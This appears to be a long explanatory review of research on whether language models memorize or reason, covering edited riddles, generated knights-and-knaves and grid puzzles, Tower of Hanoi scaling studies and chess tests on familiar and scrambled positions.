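| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| People | – | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Models that could complete more riddles also tended to solve more of them (rank correlation 0.88). Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models that completed the fewest did best on the edited versions.

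Comparing individual riddles is more informative than comparing models, because a generally stronger model might both remember more text and solve more riddles. Fascendini and colleagues checked whether a model's completion score for a riddle predicted its success on that riddle and on the edited twin. A score one standard deviation higher went with 43% higher odds of solving the riddle but 24% lower odds of solving the twin. That decrease would take a 50% success rate on the twin down to about 43%. If memorized riddles were simply easier, higher scores should have gone with more success on both versions.

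This is still a correlation, since nobody controlled which riddles the models had seen in training. The most widely copied riddles may also have the most recognizable style, which could prompt a model to look for a trick even if it didn't remember the answer. The coding of the errors doesn't separate remembering the answer from recognizing the style. Of the models' errors on edited riddles, 90.8% involved an inventive reinterpretation, but this category includes both the original riddle's trick and any new one.

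The argument that looking for a trick is reasonable because most riddles have one may hold when the wording leaves the matter open. In the cowboy riddle, however, the trick is needed to resolve a contradiction, and the word "Monday" removes that contradiction. People used inventive answers on 63.3% of the riddles but only 11.6% of the edited versions, while models used them on 82.7% and 49.7%.

A model can remember a riddle and still solve an edited version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86.0% of the edited ones, compared with 34.6% for Claude. The reason is unclear. Fascendini and colleagues report that they turned reasoning off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons by default without showing it, that could account for some of its lead.

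### When the model may be correcting the user

A model might give the original puzzle's answer because it treats the edit as the user's mistake. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues include an edited puzzle where that reading would be understandable. In the original, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if they all go the same way around, which happens in two of the eight combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. The edited version says that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which makes the chance zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One of them wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".

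Such a correction can be the most helpful response in everyday use. If ten people misremember the cowboy riddle for every one who changes it on purpose, about 91% of those who write "Monday" want the original answer about the horse. A careful assistant would point out that it was changing the question, as one model did with the ants. An evaluator should record such answers separately from those that ignore the edit.

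The simplest way to test the objection is to tell the model that the question contains no mistake. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, did this with 158 pairs of short puzzles in Chinese. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the model must say when they meet. In the edited version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The average score across 25 model configurations was about 73% on the originals and 21% on the edited puzzles.

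The researchers then added a prompt that told the models the problems were guaranteed to be correct and to follow their literal meaning. The average score on the edited puzzles rose to only about 26%. o1 gained the most, from 29.9% to 41.0%, while a few models got slightly worse. The prompt also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals from 81.9% to 44.4%, and the researchers noticed that models often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and would not give a definite answer.

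Telling a model that the problem is correct was a flawed test for some of the puzzles, because it could encourage the model to assume that a solution exists. Thirty-two of the edited puzzles have no solution, such as one that asks for an odd ball to be found with an inaccurate balance. So despite the small average gain, more than a few of the errors may have been attempts to correct the user.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a broader warning on their 149 edited puzzles. They told models not to use outside knowledge or memorized solutions, or assume anything the puzzle left unstated. All five open models they tested scored higher with this prompt, with gains ranging from 4.7 points (Llama, 30.9% to 35.6%) to 10.1 points (InternLM, 26.8% to 36.9%). The same prompt also included instructions to read the problem twice, show every step and check the answer, so the gains cannot be credited to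 the warning alone.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it did not mistake the edit for a typo and correct it. Malek and colleagues took a puzzle in which four people and their supplies, weighing 290 kg in total, must cross a river, and raised the boat's capacity from 100 to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the load and noted that it was within the limit. It then claimed that they could not all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg" and proposed five crossings. Claude had accepted the new capacity, so it was not restoring a number it thought the user had mistyped.

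*ReverseMath* (2026), which rewrites math problems to ask for a different quantity, includes a similar case in which the correct answer changed from 20 to −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, stated that a number of feet could not be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20, although the expression equals 99. A negative length might justify suspecting a mistake in the problem, but nothing in the working leads to 20. Models returned the original answer more often on older benchmarks than on newer ones, which is consistent with memorization.

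### Longer reasoning does not always help

Reasoning traces provide the strongest evidence that models treat edits to a puzzle as mistakes. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 80 trivialized variants of ten types of puzzle. One is based on the Fibonacci rabbit problem, in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the variant, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. One reasoning model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and returned to the sequence. In another case, a model treated the statement that a puzzle was *not* the Tower of Hanoi as a typo.

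The researchers ran several models with and without reasoning. Yan and colleagues did the same for two models on their Chinese puzzles. The table shows the percentage of edited puzzles each model solved.

| Study | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Jang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
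| Jang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Yan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8 | 25.1 |
| Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.4 | 23.8 |

Reasoning greatly lowered the scores of three models and made little difference in the other comparisons. The large drops do not seem to come from missing the edit. Jang and colleagues had another model read the first 15 paragraphs of each trace and judge whether they reflected the puzzle's conditions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B passed this check 96.3% of the time but solved only 37.2% of the puzzles. The judge was lenient, accepting a partial match with the reference solution, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The model's reasoning often seems to include the new condition at first and then reject it. Similarly, the attention of chess experts in the Einstellung experiments kept returning to a familiar solution.

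To follow this process across a trace, Jang and colleagues converted each paragraph into a numerical representation of its meaning and calculated the share of paragraphs that were closer in meaning to the original puzzle's solution than to the edited puzzle's. Accuracy hardly changed until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the share grew as the reasoning went on. An evaluator could use the same measure to find intrusions in traces too long to read, although two solutions that use similar vocabulary would be hard to tell apart.

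Three warnings about typing errors were tested on edited and unedited math problems, but not on the puzzles. The most effective one raised Qwen3-32B's score from 29.6% to 42.7% on one set of edited problems and from 30.6% to 40.5% on another, without lowering its scores on the unedited ones. Cutting the reasoning short raised the score on the first set even more, to 51.5%, but lowered the score on the unedited problems from 72.8% to 28.7%.

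Other results favor reasoning models. In Malek and colleagues' study, o3 had the best score on the trivialized variants and the smallest gap. On Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-4o scored 29.5%, about half of o3's score. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. But these are different models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, run with reasoning, solved 54.4%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run without it, solved 46.3%. The older model still solved 25 puzzles that the newer one missed.

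The type of edit may also matter. When an edit makes a puzzle trivial, the obvious answer is right, and a model that reasons at length has more chances to doubt it. Reasoning models should have more of an advantage on variants that still take several steps. None of these studies tested a model from late 2026 in reasoning mode, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models make such errors.

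### Edited puzzles with more than one good answer

Editing a well-tested puzzle can leave it with several defensible answers, or none. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, a man calls his dog from across a river on a hot, rainy day. The dog crosses without a bridge and without getting any fur wet, and the expected explanation is that it is bald. The researchers acknowledge that a frozen river is also plausible but count it as wrong. Ice is a poor explanation on a hot, rainy day, but an open question like this can still have answers that are missing from the answer key. The researchers therefore rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to limit the possible answers. In the new version of the dog puzzle, the solver must choose whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely.

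Two of the studies edited the same riddle about three dangerous rooms, and one version is much clearer than the other. In the original, the safe room contains lions that haven't eaten for three years, so they must be dead. Both teams shortened the time to three days. Fascendini and colleagues also emptied the first room, which makes it the obvious choice. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues filled it with a "fireplace of raging fires" and expected solvers to realize that a fire in a fireplace is harmless. GPT, Gemini and Claude all claimed that the lions would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone, which is a clear intrusion of the original answer. But a model that realized the lions were still dangerous might also have considered the fires deadly, and its answer would have been marked wrong too.

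Translation can create the same problem. In Yan and colleagues' car puzzle, the Chinese wording clearly means that the cars drive apart. The English version says that they travel "in the opposite directions", which can also describe cars approaching each other. o1 also failed on the English version, but this is weak evidence of recall because the original puzzle's answer fits one natural reading of the English.

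Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but while scoring they found that others also worked. For example, the cowboy who leaves on Monday could be riding a horse named Sunday, so they accepted logically valid alternatives like this in their main analysis. Accepting only the planned answers lowered people's score on the original riddles from 50.5% to 36.7%. Under both rules, the models did better on the original riddles and people did better on the edited versions, so the main finding does not depend on which rule is used.

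The answer to the original puzzle needs checking too. In the original version of the sock puzzle that o1 misread, the man has 21 blue, 15 black and 17 red socks and wants to be certain of getting a black pair. Malek and colleagues list the answer as 38, but he could draw all 38 blue and red socks first, so he must draw 40. A short program that checked the worst case would have caught the mistake.

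## Generating new instances and new rules by program

Editing famous puzzles by hand is slow and error-prone, but a program can produce thousands of new instances. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark from Apple researchers, turned school math problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models did worse when only the numbers changed. Later generators also create the logic of each puzzle, so there is no original for a model to recall.

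### The steps of a generator

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a generator for knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which characters are truthful knights and which are lying knaves.

The program first gives each character a random statement, made of simple claims joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if". In an invented example, Zoe says that Liam is a knave and Mia is a knight. Liam says that he and Zoe are the same type. Mia says that Zoe is a knight.

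A solver then looks for combinations in which each character is a knight exactly when that character's statement is true. Three characters allow eight combinations, and only one works here. If Liam is a knight, he and Zoe are the same type, so Zoe is a knight. If Liam is a knave, they are different types, so Zoe is still a knight. Zoe's statement is therefore true, which makes Liam a knave and Mia a knight.

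The program should keep a puzzle only if it has exactly one solution. Suppose Liam had said Zoe is a knave. Then either Zoe and Mia would be knights and Liam a knave, or the reverse, and an evaluator that stored only one of these answers would mark the other wrong. Xie and colleagues estimate that about 30% of random eight-character puzzles have a single solution, so a program has to generate about 330 to get 100 usable ones.

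The next step is to estimate difficulty. The number of characters is a rough guide. A more precise guide is how often the solver has to guess and how often a guess leads to a contradiction, although a puzzle that is easy for a solver may still be hard for a language model.

The program then writes the puzzle out in words, using templates and varied names. A mistake in a template can affect every puzzle that uses it. For example, *HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes a template for Binario, a puzzle about filling a grid with zeros and ones. The template ends with a request for the model to solve a "star battle puzzle", which is a different game.

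Finally, the evaluator keeps the random seeds private. A seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, and anyone who has both the program and the seed can recreate the exact test. Secrecy matters less when there are very many possible puzzles. Xie and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁴ different eight-character puzzles, so training a model on a billion of them would cover only about one in 10¹⁵. But there are so few two-character puzzles that the researchers could use only 200 for training, and a model can become familiar with such a small set even if the seed stays secret.

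### Scoring memorization after a small change

Xie and colleagues also wrote a program that makes small changes to a puzzle's logic. It replaces one character's whole statement or changes one simple claim inside a statement, and keeps the result only if the answer changes. In the invented puzzle, changing one claim could make Zoe say that Liam is a knight and Mia is a knight, which makes all three knights. Replacing Liam's whole statement with "Zoe and Mia are the same type" makes Liam a knight and the other two knaves. The changed puzzles are about as hard as the original.

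The researchers' memorization score is

memorization score = accuracy × share of solved puzzles that the model fails after the change

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and then solves the changed versions of 50 of those 80. It has failed 30 of the 80 changed versions, or 37.5%, so its score is 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30. The score is the share of all puzzles that the model solved only in their original form.

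A low memorization score does not show that a model reasons, because a model that solves few puzzles also scores low. A model that solves two puzzles in 100, for example, cannot score above 0.02, so Xie and colleagues say that accuracy has to be checked separately.

Ordinary mistakes also raise the score. A model that has memorized nothing and solves any puzzle of this difficulty 80% of the time will score about 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 if its mistakes are independent. At 50% accuracy, it would score 0.25. An evaluator therefore needs to compute the same score on puzzles the model has never seen, and treat the result as evidence of memorization only if the model scores higher on the familiar puzzles than on the new ones.

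### Memorizing and learning together

Before any special training, only one of the models that Xie and colleagues tested solved more than 70% of the two-character puzzles or more than 11% of the eight-character ones. That model, OpenAI's o1, solved 86% of the eight-character puzzles.

The researchers then trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on 1,000 puzzles of a single size, either with worked steps or with answers alone. Because they chose the training puzzles, they knew which ones the models had seen. GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all of its three-character and five-character training puzzles. Memorization scores were higher on training puzzles than on new ones and reached about 0.5 on eight-character training puzzles. The models did better with new wording than with changed logic. They solved almost none of the puzzles that defined knights as liars and knaves as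 truthful.

Yet the models also got better at puzzles they had not seen. Training on one size generally improved accuracy on the other sizes. As Llama trained, its memorization score rose even though it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. Both can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. For example, if accuracy rises from 20% to 100% while the share drops from 80% to 50%, the score rises from 0.16 to 0.50.

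The largest improvement came from more data. GPT-4o mini solved almost no eight-character puzzles at first, but after training on 10,000 of them with answers alone, it solved 52% of new ones. Training only on wrong answers still improved Llama, perhaps because most of those answers labeled some characters correctly, but it did not improve GPT-4o mini.

Xie and colleagues also tried to predict which puzzles a model had solved by reasoning. They took three-character training puzzles that the model got right and labeled each one "reasoning" if the model also solved the changed version and "memorization" if it did not. They then used a simple classifier to separate the two groups. AUC, the usual measure of success, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random "reasoning" puzzle above a random "memorization" puzzle, so guessing scores 0.5. With text features such as word counts, the classifier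 scored 0.63 for GPT-4o mini trained on answers alone and 0.79 for the version trained on worked steps. For Llama, it scored 0.63 with text features and 0.70 with the model's internal activity.

These results are better than chance but far too weak to settle individual cases. The labels are also unreliable, because a model that reasoned through both versions could still get the second wrong. The study covers only small or older models from 2024, trained much more narrowly than a general-purpose model. Its most lasting lesson is probably that a model can both memorize a set of puzzles and learn to solve new ones, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

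### Unusual versions of ten games

Liang and colleagues used programs to alter puzzles from ten games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and logic grids. The resulting set, HardcoreLogic, contains 5,250 puzzles, which they compared with 1,389 standard puzzles from the same games. Some of the new puzzles are larger or have less direct clues. Others look different, for example a Sudoku with irregular regions or with letters in place of digits. Some change the rules, for example by requiring both diagonals of a Sudoku to contain every digit, and some have no solution, which the model has to recognize.

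In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Liang and colleagues report that the average accuracy of 21 models fell from about 64% on the standard puzzles to about 35% on HardcoreLogic. Many of the new puzzles are harder, so the drop cannot be attributed to unfamiliarity alone. To separate the causes, the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type of change altered the open models' accuracy. The table shows some of the results in percentage points. A dash means the researchers did not apply that change to that game.

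| Game | Larger search | Tighter or vaguer clues | New form | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binario | −74.1 | −2.5 | – | – |
| Hitori (erasing repeated numbers) | −43.5 | – | −4.4 | – |
| Sudoku | −39.1 | – | −23.1 | −14.0 |
| Logic grids | – | −33.6 | – | – |
| Minesweeper | −25.5 | – | −0.1 | −29.6 |
| Tower of Hanoi | – | – | −22.5 | – |

Increasing the puzzle size lowered scores the most. Models were also limited to 32,768 tokens, and an attempt that reached the limit before finishing counted as wrong, which probably lowered scores most on the larger puzzles.

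In Minesweeper, a number normally shows how many of the neighboring cells contain mines. Under the new rule, it shows how many separate clusters those mines form, so three touching mines count as one. A solver needed fewer decisions on these puzzles than on the standard ones, yet the models' accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Replacing the digits with letters barely lowered accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols did not cause the drop. Liang and colleagues conclude that simple pattern matching failed under the new rule. But a player also has to keep track of which mines touch, and the count of solver decisions may not include that extra work.

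The Sudoku figures are harder to interpret. An added rule matters only if the ordinary rules allow several solutions, so the researchers had to leave more cells empty, and those extra empty cells may account for part of the 14-point loss.

Liang and colleagues' results on Skyscraper show that hiding clues can raise a model's accuracy when the generator doesn't check for a unique solution. The solver fills a grid with building heights so that the number of buildings visible from each side matches the clues. On 5×5 grids, where the program still guaranteed one solution, hiding some of the clues lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 41.3% to 24.5%. On 6×6 grids, where the program didn't guarantee this, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 5.0%. They suggest that having more valid solutions made it easier to guess one.

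*HardcoreLogic* attributes the overall drop to heavy reliance on memorized stereotypes, but its error analysis only partly supports this. The researchers sampled 50 wrong answers from each of four models and had three other models classify them. The category closest to an intrusion, applying a more common but unsuitable method, accounted for 2% to 14% of each model's errors. Misunderstanding the puzzle accounted for 2% to 22%, and invented facts or steps were more common, at 24% to 58%. The three classifying models often disagreed, so these shares are rough.

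### The Tower of Hanoi as a test of size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, made four puzzles larger without changing their rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the fewest moves for n disks, then

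M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On every puzzle, each model's accuracy dropped to nearly zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left.

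In these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, and with ten disks it often made around 100 correct moves before its first mistake. But it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, making its first mistake after about four. In that puzzle, three actors and their three agents must cross in a boat that holds two people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present.

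*The Illusion of Thinking* suggests that larger river crossings of this kind are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. The number of possible positions does not explain the difference. Six people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in 2⁷ = 128 ways, counting unsafe ones, and eight disks on three pegs in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways.

The explanation is plausible but untested, since the researchers could not search the models' training data. It also fits the three-pair puzzle poorly, because that puzzle has the same logic as the old and widely published problem of three jealous husbands and their wives. Claude may not have recognized that problem when it was about actors and agents. Another possible explanation is that Hanoi needs no search, because a simple rule gives every move, while a river crossing has dead ends.

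### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, objected, among other things, that models may reach their output limit or cut their answers short. In someone else's replication, a model solving Hanoi wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also pointed out that the Apple researchers had tested river crossings with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and had counted every attempt as a failure.

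The objection that some of the puzzles are unsolvable is correct. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the crossings with six or more pairs, but replied that models mostly failed starting at three pairs, where a solution exists.

The objection about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and even 12 disks take about 41,000, which fits within Claude's and DeepSeek-R1's 64,000-token limit. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit and suggests that they may misjudge how much they can write. But a model that stops early leaves a correct, unfinished list, whereas the Apple researchers found that first mistakes on eight disks came at around move 40.

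They also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks when it always chose the most probable token. With some randomness, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks.

Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and several succeeded in almost every trial, though there were few trials. This shows that they knew the method, but they could have memorized the program instead of working it out, because the puzzle is a standard example in programming textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues give the same reason for not allowing models to use code.

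Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep each reply short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

River crossing gave very different results. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini solved every size tried with a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that Claude had failed. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The solution is long but simple. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across after 197 trips. Gemini struggled most with five pairs and a three-person boat, which takes only 11 trips, so the length of a solution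 is a poor guide to how much thought it takes to find.

More recent results depend on whether a model can run code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on long chains of logic in circuits. Without tools, both still failed on the longest problems, but letting them write and run code largely prevented this. Models have also improved at planning without tools, as Corrêa and colleagues' generated problems showed. None of these studies covers a model from late 2026, so the disk counts at which the 2025 models failed may not be current limits.

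### Stamina as well as reasoning

Rare mistakes add up in a larger puzzle, just as translation errors do when a long puzzle is retold. The next table shows the chance of finishing the Tower of Hanoi without an error, assuming that every move is equally likely to be correct and that the model never repairs a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
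| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right would seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle somewhere between five and ten disks, although its method had not changed. For the same reason, small gains in accuracy greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates the length of task that a model can finish half the time. By that measure, raising accuracy per move from 99% to 99.9% extends the task from about 69 moves to about 693. The same study found that real models' accuracy does not stay constant over long tasks, so the table is a simplification.

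The Apple researchers' own results suggest that much of the models' difficulty was in carrying out the method. When the prompt included the method for Tower of Hanoi, models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers took this as evidence that models struggle to follow logical steps. It also means the models weren't held back by having to find the method, so the test could not show whether they had recalled it or worked it out.

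Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, repeated the test in a way that ruled out a memorized list of moves. They labeled ten disks in a random order instead of by size, supplied the method, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They explain this by tiny errors in how the model attends to earlier text, which build up until one of them changes a token. In its simplest case, their formula is

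accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. Accuracy therefore stays high for a while and then falls quickly, which can look like a sudden failure of reasoning.

The formula fitted the Hanoi results well for all three models tested: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But a good fit does not prove that the proposed mechanism is right. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, then worked again once the researchers forced the model to follow one fixed method.

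Splitting a puzzle into single steps can remove most of the need for a model to stay accurate over a long solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that does this and chooses each step by a vote among model calls. It completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This shows that the system is reliable, but it is almost no evidence of whether the models could have discovered the solution.

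An evaluator can separate finding a method from carrying it out by supplying the method in one condition and withholding it in another. If a model fails equally in both, the larger puzzle is mainly testing whether the model can carry out many steps without error. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the method and also asks for the position after every move, which distinguishes choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

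Another option is to make a puzzle less familiar without making it longer. In HardcoreLogic's Hanoi puzzles, the disks can start scattered across the pegs. With three pegs, gathering n disks onto one peg takes at most 2ⁿ − 1 moves, the same number as the standard puzzle requires. But the memorized sequence no longer applies, so the solver has to work out where to begin. The 22.5-point loss on the altered Hanoi puzzles therefore suggests reliance on the standard solution more strongly than a failure on a taller stack would, although planning from a scattered start may also be harder.

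### When models train on the same kind of puzzle

A newly generated instance can still belong to a familiar type. Developers can use generators to produce training data, because a program supplies unlimited puzzles and checks the answers automatically. Eight of the ten games in HardcoreLogic take their standard puzzles from Enigmata, a collection of generated puzzles meant to improve models' logical reasoning. Liang and colleagues also released their own puzzles and code, and recommend the generator for building training material. A model released later may have been trained on the same variants that were unusual in 2025.

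In Xie and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of fresh eight-character puzzles. An evaluator who knew nothing about its training might have taken this as a sign of general logical ability. The model had learned something that worked on new puzzles, but it learned this by practicing one kind of problem, and it may not help with others. Fresh instances rule out exact memorization but not pattern-based reasoning.

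Private seeds don't help when the model has learned the type of puzzle rather than particular instances, so the evaluator has to keep some of the rules private as well. In a knights-and-knaves test, for example, the program could add one spy who is free to lie or tell the truth, which would require only a small change to the solver. Puzzle books already include such characters, so the model may have seen this rule too. Combining it with another, such as a ban on two knaves sitting next to each other, makes it less likely that the model has practiced on the same kind of puzzle. The solver then has to check again that each puzzle has only one solution, and a few easy puzzles can show whether the model has understood the new rules.

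## Giving language models familiar and scrambled chess positions

The ordinary rules of chess allow about 10⁴³ positions, by Claude Shannon's estimate, and people have played or written about only a tiny fraction of them, so an evaluator can find unfamiliar problems without inventing a new rule. The evaluator can then compare a language model's moves in well-known and unknown positions, as Chase and Simon compared recall of real and scrambled boards. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 recent chess studies and found that research on language models focuses particularly on whether the models represent the board correctly and cope with new situations. They warn that a strong move is not necessarily evidence of planning.

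Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) ran the closest equivalent of the scrambled-board experiment in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They had no access to the models' training data, so they used a database of games to estimate which positions it probably contained.

### Three sets of 500 positions

The familiar positions come from a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. A program worked outward from the starting position and kept each position that had occurred at least 1,000 times, until it had 500. All 500 are opening positions, and both sides nearly always have all their pieces. Books, forums and game records cover such positions at length, usually with recommended replies.

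For the second set, the program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. The resulting positions look odd, but most of the pieces and pawns are still near their usual places.

The scrambled positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The set excluded boards with pawns on impossible squares, boards where the game was already over, and boards where the side that had just moved was in check.

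The models received each position in FEN, a standard notation that describes the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. Black's back row at the start of a game is "rnbqkbnr", and an empty row is "8". The models were prompted for the strongest move and a reason of at most three sentences.

### Scoring a move in centipawns

Chess engines express an advantage in pawns, and a *centipawn* is a hundredth of a pawn. The centipawn loss of a move is

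loss = evaluation before the move − evaluation after the move

with both evaluations taken from the side of the player who moves. If White is ahead by 1.20 pawns and a careless move reduces the lead to 0.90, the loss is 30 centipawns. A loss below 10 means that the move was practically as good as the engine's choice, while a loss well above 100 is a blunder. Pleiss and colleagues used the engine Stockfish for the evaluations and limited the loss on any one move to between 0 and 1,000.

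An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the same as being checkmated. The average therefore depends on both how good a model's legal moves are and how often it makes illegal ones. A model that makes illegal moves in 10% of positions and loses 50 centipawns in the rest averages 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50 = 145, and more than two thirds of that comes from the penalty.

The researchers added two players for comparison. One picked legal moves at random, so it followed the rules but had no skill. The other was Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing itself, without human games. With two seconds per position, Leela lost 25.1 centipawns on average and never made an illegal move.

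### Worse play on stranger boards

Every model did best on the familiar positions and worst on the scrambled ones. The table gives the average centipawn loss, with the percentage of illegal moves in parentheses.

| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 14.0 (0.2) | 207.2 (8.2) | 728.6 (51.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 34.8 (2.2) | 434.1 (17.0) | 829.7 (72.0) |
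| GPT-3.5 | 648.2 (62.8) | 893.4 (82.4) | 989.5 (95.8) |
| GPT-4o | 174.5 (14.4) | 514.2 (28.0) | 849.4 (67.6) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 55.5 (3.0) | 440.8 (21.0) | 838.0 (65.0) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9.3 (0.0) | 69.5 (0.0) | 286.8 (12.4) |

Models gave each move in two notations. The GPT rows differ slightly from the main results because they come from a second analysis, which used the other notation and a shallower engine search. In the main analysis, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost 11.7 centipawns on familiar positions and 298.8 on scrambled ones.

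In one of the familiar positions, the Ruy López opening, GPT-5 chose the Bird's Defense with minimal reasoning and the Morphy Defense with moderate reasoning, both replies from published theory. In one of the scrambled positions, White's king is in check. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 ignored the check and tried an illegal knight move. With moderate reasoning, it found a legal capture, but the move gave up a winning position and lowered White's evaluation by 992 centipawns.

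With very little or no reasoning, the GPT models lost more than the random player in every set, except GPT-5 on familiar positions. Much of this loss came from the penalty for illegal moves, which the random player never incurs. When the researchers counted only legal moves, GPT-5 lost about a quarter as much as the random player on familiar positions, but none of the three GPT models did better than the random player on scrambled ones.

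### Whether reasoning mainly amplifies memory

GPT-5 played far better with moderate reasoning in all three sets. But Pleiss and colleagues noticed that the ratio of its loss on scrambled boards to its loss on familiar ones rose from about 16 to about 25. They conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization.

The numbers behind this claim can be recovered from the reported percentages. On familiar positions, reasoning cut the loss by 77.24% to 11.72 centipawns, so the loss with minimal reasoning was

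11.72 ÷ (1 − 0.7724) ≈ 51

On scrambled positions, reasoning cut it by 64.69% to 298.81, so it had been

298.81 ÷ (1 − 0.6469) ≈ 846

With reasoning, the ratio rose from 16.6 (846 ÷ 51) to 24.9 (299 ÷ 12), while the difference fell from 795 centipawns to 287. The gap therefore widened by about half when measured as a ratio, but shrank by almost two thirds when measured as a difference.

The next table repeats the calculation for the second notation, first with all moves and then with legal moves only. The ratios use unrounded losses.

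| Moves counted | GPT-5 reasoning | Familiar loss | Scrambled loss | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, all moves | Minimal | 51 | 846 | 16.4 | 795 |
| Main analysis, all moves | Moderate | 12 | 299 | 25.5 | 287 |
| Second notation, all moves | Minimal | 56 | 838 | 15.1 | 782 |
| Second notation, all moves | Moderate | 9 | 287 | 30.9 | 278 |
| Second notation, legal moves only | Minimal | 26 | 537 | 20.4 | 511 |
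| Second notation, legal moves only | Moderate | 9 | 186 | 20.0 | 177 |

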